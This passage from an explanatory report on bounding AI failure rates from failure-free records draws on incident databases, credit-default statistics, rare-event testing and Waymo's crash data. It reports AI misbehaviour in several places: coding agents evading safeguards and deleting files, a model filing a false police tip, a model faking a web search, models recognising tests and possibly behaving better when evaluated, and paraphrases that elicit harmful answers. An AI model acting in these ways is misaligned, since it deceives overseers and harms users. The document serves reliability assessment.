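Where the law requires every event of a certain kind to be registered, an assessor can check how many of those events also appear in another record. The best opportunity for this is in California, where companies testing driverless cars on public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories.

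The database contains 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of those 128 months. From January 2019, when the comparison begins, it never has more than four in a month, while the mandatory register has up to 22. The register contains at least one collision in every month of the comparison, including the 46 months for which the database is empty.

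The two sources also disagree about when things got worse. The correlation between their monthly counts is only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting never makes it statistically significant. The paper then sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", once from each source. The labels agree in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

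(15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Perfect agreement would give 1. (The paper counts 85 months in this comparison, although the dates it gives span 74.) Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the database's 46 empty months are all labelled "No Evidenced Occurrence", a label that no month in the register gets. The labels agree in about a third of the other 39 months.

Neither kappa nor the ratio of incidents to mandatory reports is an estimate of d. Kappa compares labels for whole months. The ratio is 75/793, or about 9%, but the paper doesn't say which period the 793 reports in the register cover, and the 75 incidents include some outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision. The register also includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Estimating d would require taking each collision that meets one definition and looking for it in the database.

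Even a careful match would assume that the register is complete. Using the result for chatbots would also assume that their failures are about as likely to reach the news as car crashes are, which is hard to believe when most chatbot failures happen in private conversations.

### Which failures go missing

Journalists choose stories for their news value, so d differs between kinds of failure in databases built on the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that these databases favour incidents that are novel, emotive or deadly and tend to miss technical ones. They instead searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X for signs of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users didn't intend. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Some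 involved coding agents that got around safeguards and deleted important files.

Incidents reported in online posts are also a biased sample, because a user has to notice the behaviour, take a screenshot and post it. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If the growth in discussion reflects people's readiness to report, incidents still rose almost threefold after adjusting for it. Wider use of AI agents could explain that rise, so the figures don't show that any one agent became less reliable.

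Public attention can change d from month to month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates that recorded deepfake incidents rose by 88% when Google searches for the term rose by one standard deviation, though the effect was not statistically significant. Attention can also make incidents appear to rise when they are falling. The driverless taxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory register fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the news-based database went up because of the coverage.

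Companies know much more about their own failures than journalists do, but they have reasons not to share what they know. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) draws on eight years of building the AI Incident Database to describe the legal risk. A list of incidents documents harms, which plaintiffs need in order to sue for damages. Courts can also order a company to hand over internal documents, so a frank account of what went wrong could become evidence against the people who wrote it. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

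Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. If an assessor asks such a company for its incidents, it may therefore truthfully answer that it has none. It is better to ask for the complaints and bug reports and apply the definition of failure to them. Lawyers may resist, and McGregor advises in-house counsel to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That would help engineers fix faults, but it could leave an outside assessor with no failures to count.

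### Late reports

Failures that somebody eventually records can still be missing when the assessor calculates the bound. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they then found it in their files, marked as spam.

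Anyone compiling a public record in September would have counted no failures in July. The police had received the tip and their system had filtered it out, but nobody had identified it as an AI failure. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of unintended action, including wrongly submitting sensitive forms on real websites. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Low-impact failures like these probably take the longest to discover, because nobody is hurt and few people have a reason to look.

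Reports of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database appear an average of 170 days after the incident. The delay model fitted to these data gives a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports account for most of the average. Some of these late reports may be follow-up stories, since the 75 incidents have 565 reports. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay is one day.

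Epidemiologists correct for late reports by *nowcasting*, which scales up recent counts according to the share of cases that usually arrive later. The deepfake study multiplies its newest month by up to five. Multiplying zero by five still gives zero, however, so for a clean record the assessor has to reduce the exposure instead. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 sessions a month for six months, everyone's failures eventually reach the record, and earlier products suggest these delays:

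| Month | Sessions | Share of failures recorded so far | Effective sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| One month earlier | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Two months earlier | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Three oldest months | 3,000 | 100% | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | | 4,500 |

The bound rises from 0.05% to 0.067%. For the newest month alone it rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, which matters if the assessor restarted the count after a recent update. Growing traffic raises the bound further, because a larger share of the sessions is new. If traffic had doubled every month, fewer than half of the sessions would count and the bound would more than double. If some failures never reach the record, the assessor also multiplies the effective total by d.

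The shares have to come from another product, since a record without incidents contains no delays to measure. They are likely to be too high for a young product, because incidents with very long delays haven't been found yet. The January break-in that Anthropic found in August would have been missing from any estimate made in the spring. An assessor with no reliable figures can leave out the newest months. In the example, leaving out the last three months gives a bound of 0.10%.

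### What developers must report

Reporting laws could raise d, but so far they cover only the most serious events. Sidhu and colleagues summarise three of them, and The Paypers, a payments news outlet, gives New York's deadline and start date in *New York RAISE Act* (2026):

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
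| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Critical safety incidents", including stolen model weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | The same critical safety incidents as in California | 72 hours |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The definition that New York shares with California includes one kind of event that need not hurt anyone, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

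An empty register under these laws will be reasonable evidence about deaths and injuries that a developer has traced to its model, but almost no evidence about wrong payments or bad advice. The false police tip probably would not have met California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the model wasn't trying to deceive Anthropic.

Developers can't report failures they haven't discovered, whatever the deadline, and penalties may discourage them from looking. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the US and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. Aviation keeps the two separate, with at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

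The US has no comparable federal system for AI. In June 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor expects a hard political fight over its terms and suggests that governments begin with security incidents, for which they already have procedures. If they do, d will rise first for break-ins and stolen data, and an assessor should not apply that higher d to other kinds of failure.

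## Adding evidence from near misses and tests

A record without failures can still contain *near misses*, events that could have led to a failure but did not. An earlier section used complaints and automatic flags only to check whether two versions of a model could share a record, but such events can also help estimate the failure rate if the assessor knows how often they turn into failures. Tests can add evidence about behaviour too rare to appear in a few thousand sessions. Either source can bring the estimate well below the zero-failure bound, but only with assumptions that the simple formula doesn't need.

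### Downgrades on the way to default

A company with a top credit rating almost never defaults within a year, but rating agencies sometimes downgrade one. *Estimating Probabilities of Default* (Schuermann and Hanson, 2004) used these downgrades to estimate default probabilities for grades without defaults. Its data cover Standard & Poor's ratings of 6,776 US borrowers from 1981 to 2002.

For each pair of grades, they divide the number of moves by the total time that borrowers spent in the starting grade. This gives a yearly rate for each move, and the rates combine into a probability of default. Suppose AA companies fall straight to CCC, the lowest grade, at a rate of 0.001 a year, and CCC companies default at a rate of 0.5 a year. A company that falls during the year has on average half the year left in which to default, so the chance of both moves in one year is roughly 0.001 × 0.5 × ½,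 or 0.025%. The full calculation adds up the probabilities of every route to default.

The table compares this chained estimate with the direct one, the share of borrowers that began a year in the grade and defaulted by its end. Figures are defaults per million borrowers a year:

| Grade | Direct estimate | Chained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | 2 |
| AA+ | 0 | 5 |
| AA | 0 | 71 |
| AA− | 256 | 32 |
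| A+ | 594 | 38 |
| BBB | 3,602 | 1,212 |
| B | 103,093 | 80,154 |

The method replaces three zeros with positive numbers, but its estimates look too low for grades where defaults did occur. For A+, the direct estimate is almost 16 times the chained one. Direct estimates for the top grades are unreliable, and the one for AA− is based on a single default in 22 years. But the chained estimate is lower for all 13 grades from AA− to B−, which is hard to attribute to chance. This is likely because the chained method treats all companies in a grade alike, regardless of their previous grades. A company that has just dropped from A+ to BBB may be much more likely to default than one that has been at BBB for years.

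The chained estimates can also depend on very few events. AA comes out riskier than AA−, the grade below it, largely because one company, TICOR Mortgage Insurance, fell from AA to CCC in December 1985. When Schuermann and Hanson redrew the company histories at random 10,000 times, the AA estimates formed separate clusters according to how many times TICOR appeared in the sample.

### A chain of three steps

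Suppose the assistant can cause a failure by telling a customer to pay a fraudulent invoice. The failure occurs only if the model produces the unsafe advice, a filter misses it, and the customer acts on it.

The assistant's own record isn't enough to estimate the whole chain. Suppose the model gave such advice in 20 of the 1,000 clean sessions, the filter missed it once, and that customer ignored it. Multiplying the observed shares gives 20/1,000 × 1/20 × 0/1, which is zero again. The credit method avoids this because other borrowers, which were already in the lower grades, show how often such borrowers default. The assessor likewise needs outside evidence for the later steps, such as a filter test and a trial with volunteers:

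| Step | Evidence | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives unsafe advice | 20 of 1,000 live sessions | 2% | 3.2% |
| Filter misses it | 25 of 500 planted examples | 5% | 7.5% |
| Customer acts on it | 30 of 100 volunteers | 30% | 41% |
| All three | Product of the steps | 0.03% | 0.10% |

Each step's upper bound has a confidence level of 98.3%, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 5%. The combined bound of 0.10% is a third of the 0.30% from the clean record alone. It covers only failures that take this route, which excludes cases such as an agent paying the invoice without asking anyone.

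The product is also too low if the same feature of the advice helps it past both the filter and the customer. Suppose 10% of the unsafe advice is subtle and the rest is blatant. The filter misses 41% of the subtle advice and 1% of the blatant, which averages 5%. Customers act on 84% of the subtle advice and 24% of the blatant, which averages 30%. Both averages match the table, but most of what gets past the filter is subtle, and customers usually believe it. The true failure rate is:

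2% × (10% × 41% × 84% + 90% × 1% × 24%) = 0.073%

That is almost two and a half times the product of the averages. An assessor who can't rule out such dependence could assume that customers act on everything the filter misses. Multiplying the 97.5% bounds for the first two steps then gives 0.22%, not much lower than the bound from the clean record. Most of the chain's advantage therefore came from assuming that the filter and the customer make unrelated mistakes.

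It is better to measure each step only on cases that got through the earlier steps. The volunteers should see the 25 examples that the filter missed, not a random sample of unsafe advice. The product is then correct even if the steps are not independent, provided that the planted examples resemble the model's real mistakes.

### Measuring rare behaviour in tests

Some recent test methods use the same idea to search for rare behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score each response for severity. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat with a higher threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each threshold, four thresholds are enough to estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The method doesn't assume that passing one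 threshold is independent of passing another, because it measures the share that passes each threshold only among prompts that passed the previous one. They tested 12 models for extremely long answers and, in the open models, repetitive ones. An estimate needed as few as 200 responses. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

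This work grew out of *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often very small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment, given random input of a specified kind. They ran about four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the target outputs even once.

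The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the target behaviour common, then weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution. If an input is 1,000 times as common under q as under p, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that ordinary sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

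Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal activity by splitting that activity into two parts and recombining them as if they were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this mainly produces overestimates. So a false assumption of independence doesn't always make a system look safer, and an assessor has to work out the direction of the error in each case.

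### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A developer may have 1,000 test queries and expect 100,000 queries in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test queries to the larger number. Because a model's answers are partly random, a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Developers can measure it even when no test has produced a failure, for example by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.

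The method has three steps:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises with P.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

A straight line on this plot means that −ln P for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds:

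| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Adding the less dangerous queries gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries, or roughly one failure per million. The zero-failure bound from 1,000 tests would be 3,000 per million. The extrapolation gives a far lower figure because it uses how close each query came to a failure and assumes that the line stays straight.

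That assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. They justify the choice by analogy with the regular improvement of language models with more training, which is suggestive but not a proof. Ten points from a small test may also lie outside the part of the tail where the theory applies. And the line can't be used to predict failures from a kind of query the test missed. If one phrasing in 10,000 always gets past the safeguards, 1,000 random test queries have a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores would show no sign of it.

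Tail assumptions are hard to check even in simpler systems. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) bounds the error rate of a cancer classifier by assuming that its scores follow a bell curve. The scores for malignant samples passed a test of that assumption, but those for benign samples failed it. Even passing the test on about 120 samples is weak evidence about errors that occur once in 10,000 cases.

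Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against much larger sets of queries. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful instructions. For four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

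The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so an assessor can't report these forecasts as 95% upper bounds. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their queries.

Measuring elicitation probabilities took a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly tracked one fixed sentence per topic, although a model can give the same harmful advice in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with importance sampling. The method alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then reweights the results to match the original model. It needs one-twentieth to one-tenth as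 many samples as ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one in a million chance of answering one query harmfully, but a 19% chance with a paraphrase of it. A forecast can therefore be far off if real users phrase their queries differently from those in the test set. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the worst cases among unseen queries, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set and contained paraphrases of the same questions.

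### When test results can join the record

If the assistant has 1,000 clean sessions in use and passes 2,000 tests, an assessor can claim 3,000 clean units and a bound of 0.10%, provided the tests use the same version and the same definition of failure, and the test inputs are a random sample of real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the mix of requests and conditions in real use the *operational profile*, and distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that measure how often a system fails.

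Counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

Tests with a different mix of requests from real use can still count if the assessor reweights them. Suppose half of 10,000 tests are hard requests, which make up 1% of real use, and the only failures are 50 of the hard ones. The raw failure rate is 0.5%, but hard requests fail 1% of the time and are 1% of real use, so the estimate for real use is 0.01%. If no test fails, reweighting leaves the estimate at zero, and the assessor has to adjust the bound instead, as for a change in the mix of sessions. Ordinary requests are 99% of real use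 but only half of the tests, so the bound doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%.

The surest way to make a test match real use is to build it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compares the rates with those it finds after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

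The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they were usually more accurate where a rate changed substantially. The worst forecast for that model was for how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated and real environments differed.

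An assessor should allow for such errors before adding simulated conversations to a record. A million conversations without a failure would give a bound of three per million if the simulation were perfect. Allowing for a 21-fold error raises this to 63 per million, or about 1 in 16,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends other tests for such risks.

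### Hard tests and recognisable tests

Developers often test with deliberately hard prompts, which usually make the failure rate look higher than it is in real use. A clean result on them should therefore be especially reassuring, provided the prompts are also hard for the model being tested. OpenAI's standard set consists of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, so a new model that fails on different prompts could look safer than it is. Where rates of prohibited content changed by at least half, this set predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulated conversations.

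A test that the model recognises has the opposite bias, because the model may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at about the same rate as real ones.

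The two biases don't reliably cancel out. In the worst case, a model never fails when it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If s is the share of tests that the model recognises, the correction for undetected failures applies with 1 − s in place of d. With 1,000 clean tests and s at 98.9%, only 11 tests count and the bound is 27%. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in at most 27% of samples. Setting s to 27% gives a bound of 0.41%. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, so the right value of s could be anywhere from 27% to 98.9%. A developer who wants to rely on the tests would do better to make them harder to recognise.

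## Setting the confidence level and working two cases through

After these corrections, someone still has to choose a confidence level and act on the result. Bank supervisors have two decades of experience with this, and their rules suggest that the right level depends on how the result will be used.

### How supervisors turn a bound into a number

Under the Basel II paragraph that Tasche quotes, a bank must add a *margin of conservatism* "related to the likely range of errors" to its estimates of the probability of default (PD), because those estimates will contain unpredictable errors. The paragraph gives no formula, and Pluto and Tasche offered the upper confidence bound as a way to calculate the margin. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator, went further and required firms to estimate PDs from the upper bound of a confidence interval, but it let each firm set the confidence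 level. Two banks with the same 800 borrowers and no defaults could therefore report PDs of 0.09% (at the 50% level) and 0.37% (at the 95% level).

Pluto and Tasche suggest that supervisors choose suitable confidence levels and apply them consistently. The same advice fits AI, because a developer that picks the level after seeing the record can pick one at which the bound meets the target. Whoever relies on the bound should therefore set the level in advance.

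The Basel Committee's minimum PD of 0.05% for companies and banks is a cruder safeguard. At the 95% level, a bank reaches that floor with about 6,000 borrower-years without a default, and more clean data can't lower the PD it may use. A similar floor for AI would prevent anyone from claiming a failure rate below a set minimum from a clean record alone, however many sessions it contained.

Supervisors and banks also use the bound to check an estimate made by another method. Komarovaitė (2026), in *Posterior-Based Estimation and Benchmark-Based Validation of Probability of Default*, proposes two such checks, each graded with a traffic-light colour: the ratio of the upper bound to the bank's own PD, and the posterior probability that the true PD is higher than the bank's figure. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 clean sessions, the 95% bound is 30 times the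 claim, and under a uniform prior there is a 90% probability that the true rate is higher. At that point the record provides almost no support for the claim, though it doesn't show that the developer is wrong. After 30,000 clean sessions, the probability that the true rate is higher falls to 5%.

### The second buffer

Pluto and Tasche want a higher confidence level where an underestimate would do more damage. They still consider moderate levels appropriate for banks, because the capital formula adds its own buffer. The formula replaces the PD with its value in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. In the one-factor model with an asset correlation of 24%, the 50% bound of 0.09% for those 800 borrowers becomes about 3.2% in such a year. That is more than eight times the ordinary 95% bound, so a bank that starts from the 50% bound still holds capital against a much higher default rate.

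AI deployments rarely have an equivalent. If a hospital reads that an assistant fails in at most 0.07% of sessions, no formula raises that figure before the hospital acts on it. An assessor who copies the banks' 50% confidence level is therefore leaving out the upward adjustment that banks use with it. At that level, an AI system whose failure rate is exactly at the permitted limit has an even chance of passing.

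Some deployments do have a buffer. Suppose the assistant can pay out at most $500 per session, and the company expects 10,000 sessions. After 1,000 clean sessions, the 50% bound allows for about seven wrong payments, costing up to $3,500. The 95% bound allows for 30, costing up to $15,000. A company that budgets for the lower figure but keeps five times as much in reserve can cover the higher one. The payment limit is a good buffer because it works whatever the failure rate is. A human reviewer is a weaker one, since someone who expects seven errors may not look hard enough to catch 30. No reserve can undo a death or a leaked password, so a confidence level below 95% would be hard to justify for failures like these.

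Pluto and Tasche also advise against using upper bounds for a few grades without defaults when the rest of the portfolio has enough data for ordinary averages. Upper bounds and averages aren't comparable. Someone choosing between two assistants can make this mistake. If the new one has no failures in 1,000 sessions and the old one has two, the new one's upper bound (0.30%) is higher than the old one's observed rate (0.20%), but it should be compared with the old one's upper bound, which is 0.63%.

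### Driverless cars and the fatality rate

Driverless cars come closer than most AI systems to having the records the credit method needs, because companies must report crashes and at least one publishes its mileage. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.00 by that rate gives 275 million miles at the 95% confidence level.

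Zhao and colleagues redid the calculation in their 2019 paper on road testing, using conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor has a prior probability θ that the cars already meet an engineering goal ε, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p, the assessor needs this many miles without a death:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

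The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The cars need 69 million miles with θ at 90%, 273 million at 50%, which is almost the same as RAND's figure, and 476 million at 10%. To justify a high θ, the assessor needs evidence from before the road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor cannot claim a rate below ε, however many miles the cars drive.

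By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If nobody had died, the 95% bound would have been 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that RAND used. But some crashes involving Waymos have been fatal. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was entering a car park, landed in front of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A copy of the federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists the severity as "Fatality". In August 2026, a third person died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the headline of CBS News' *Man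 dies after being hit by car* (2026).

With two fatal crashes by June, the numerator in the bound rises from 3.00 to 6.30. The bound becomes 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Lowering it to the human rate by RAND's method would take 578 million miles with no third fatal crash. The assessor who was 90% sure of the engineering goal now needs about three billion miles, up from 69 million, under Zhao and colleagues' formula for records with failures. Their example allows the true rate to be as low as one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and the worst-case prior puts the assessor's 90% at that rate. Two deaths would be almost impossible at that rate, so they are strong evidence against the belief that had made the requirement so low.

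These figures don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's observed rate, two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, is 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the human figure. The comparison is also rough, because RAND counted deaths while Waymo counts crashes its vehicles were involved in, whoever was at fault. An assessor could define a failure as a fatal crash that the Waymo's driving caused, which would probably exclude the motorcyclist's death. That definition would be reasonable if the assessor had chosen it before the crashes. Waymo publishes no separate result for fatalities because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one.

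### What the injury record supports

Serious injuries are common enough for a much stronger claim. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes. Three of the five areas in its data had none, so the zero-failure formula applies to them directly:

| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
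|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All five areas | 271.3 million | about 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but the upper bound there is above the human benchmark. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, and none about 15% of the time. For all five areas together, the upper bound is about a seventh of the benchmark.

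*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for the longer record. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They judged that only 22% of these were serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles.

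Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data. Without a detection probability, we can't use that mileage to bound the failure rate. Understanding AI also describes what appeared to be a sudden shutdown of the service in Wuhan in April, which left cars stopped across the city and seems to have led to several crashes. A shared factor like this can cause many failures within an hour, even after millions of miles without incident.

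Even complete crash reports omit some failures. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, so the detection probability may be close to 1 for injuries and close to 0 for obstruction.

### Software changes and the freeway pause

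Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up a growing share. Understanding AI puts the total at 170 million in December 2025, so about 101 million miles were driven in the first half of 2026. Even if none of those miles included a fatal crash, the bound for that half-year alone would be 3.0 per 100 million miles. At the same pace, a single version would need 16 months without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult.

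Waymo treats the mileage record only as a check after the fact. It evaluates each new configuration before release and sets out the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. This approach is sensible, but it means that confidence in the newest version depends mostly on the safety case.

Vehicles that run the same software also share its faults. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of driving system.

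A good safety record can fail to cover a new use, as happened with Waymo on freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, but its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. According to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page, 13 of its cars reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrections and began restoring the service in late July. On 5 November, three more cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. Another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

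Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a record of crashes would have given no warning, and the regulator acted on near misses. If none of the 16 cars in construction zones hit anybody, the chance of a collision each time a car enters one could still be as high as 17%, or 19% if the three cars near Burlingame count as one observation. The November incidents showed that the corrections made after May had not solved the problem.

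The record also has geographic gaps. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, but the mileage to June comes from five.

### An invented assistant with two million clean sessions

Most AI systems have no record comparable to Waymo's. Suppose an assistant that can make payments has handled 2 million sessions without a recorded wrong payment. The simple formula gives a 95% bound of 0.00015%, or about three failures in 2 million sessions.

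Only 500,000 of the sessions used the current version. The assessor counts the 1.5 million older ones at a weight of 0.2, which assumes that the current failure rate is at most five times the old one. This leaves 800,000 effective sessions. Planted failures suggest that a quarter of wrong payments reach the record, so d is 0.25 and the effective number drops to N = 200,000. The assessor also assumes a within-group correlation r of 0.0001 and treats all the sessions as one group. With M = 1/r − 1, or 9,999, the beta-binomial model then gives approximately:

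Upper bound = 3.00 / (M × ln(1 + N/M))

The logarithm is 3.04, so the bound is 0.0098%, about 66 times the simple bound. Over the next 2 million sessions, it allows almost 200 wrong payments instead of three. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes 3.00/N, the ordinary rule of three.

The corrections do not simply multiply:

| Corrections applied | Bound | Multiple of the simple bound |
|---|---|---|
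| None | 0.00015% | 1 |
| Older versions | 0.00037% | 2.5 |
| Undetected failures | 0.0006% | 4 |
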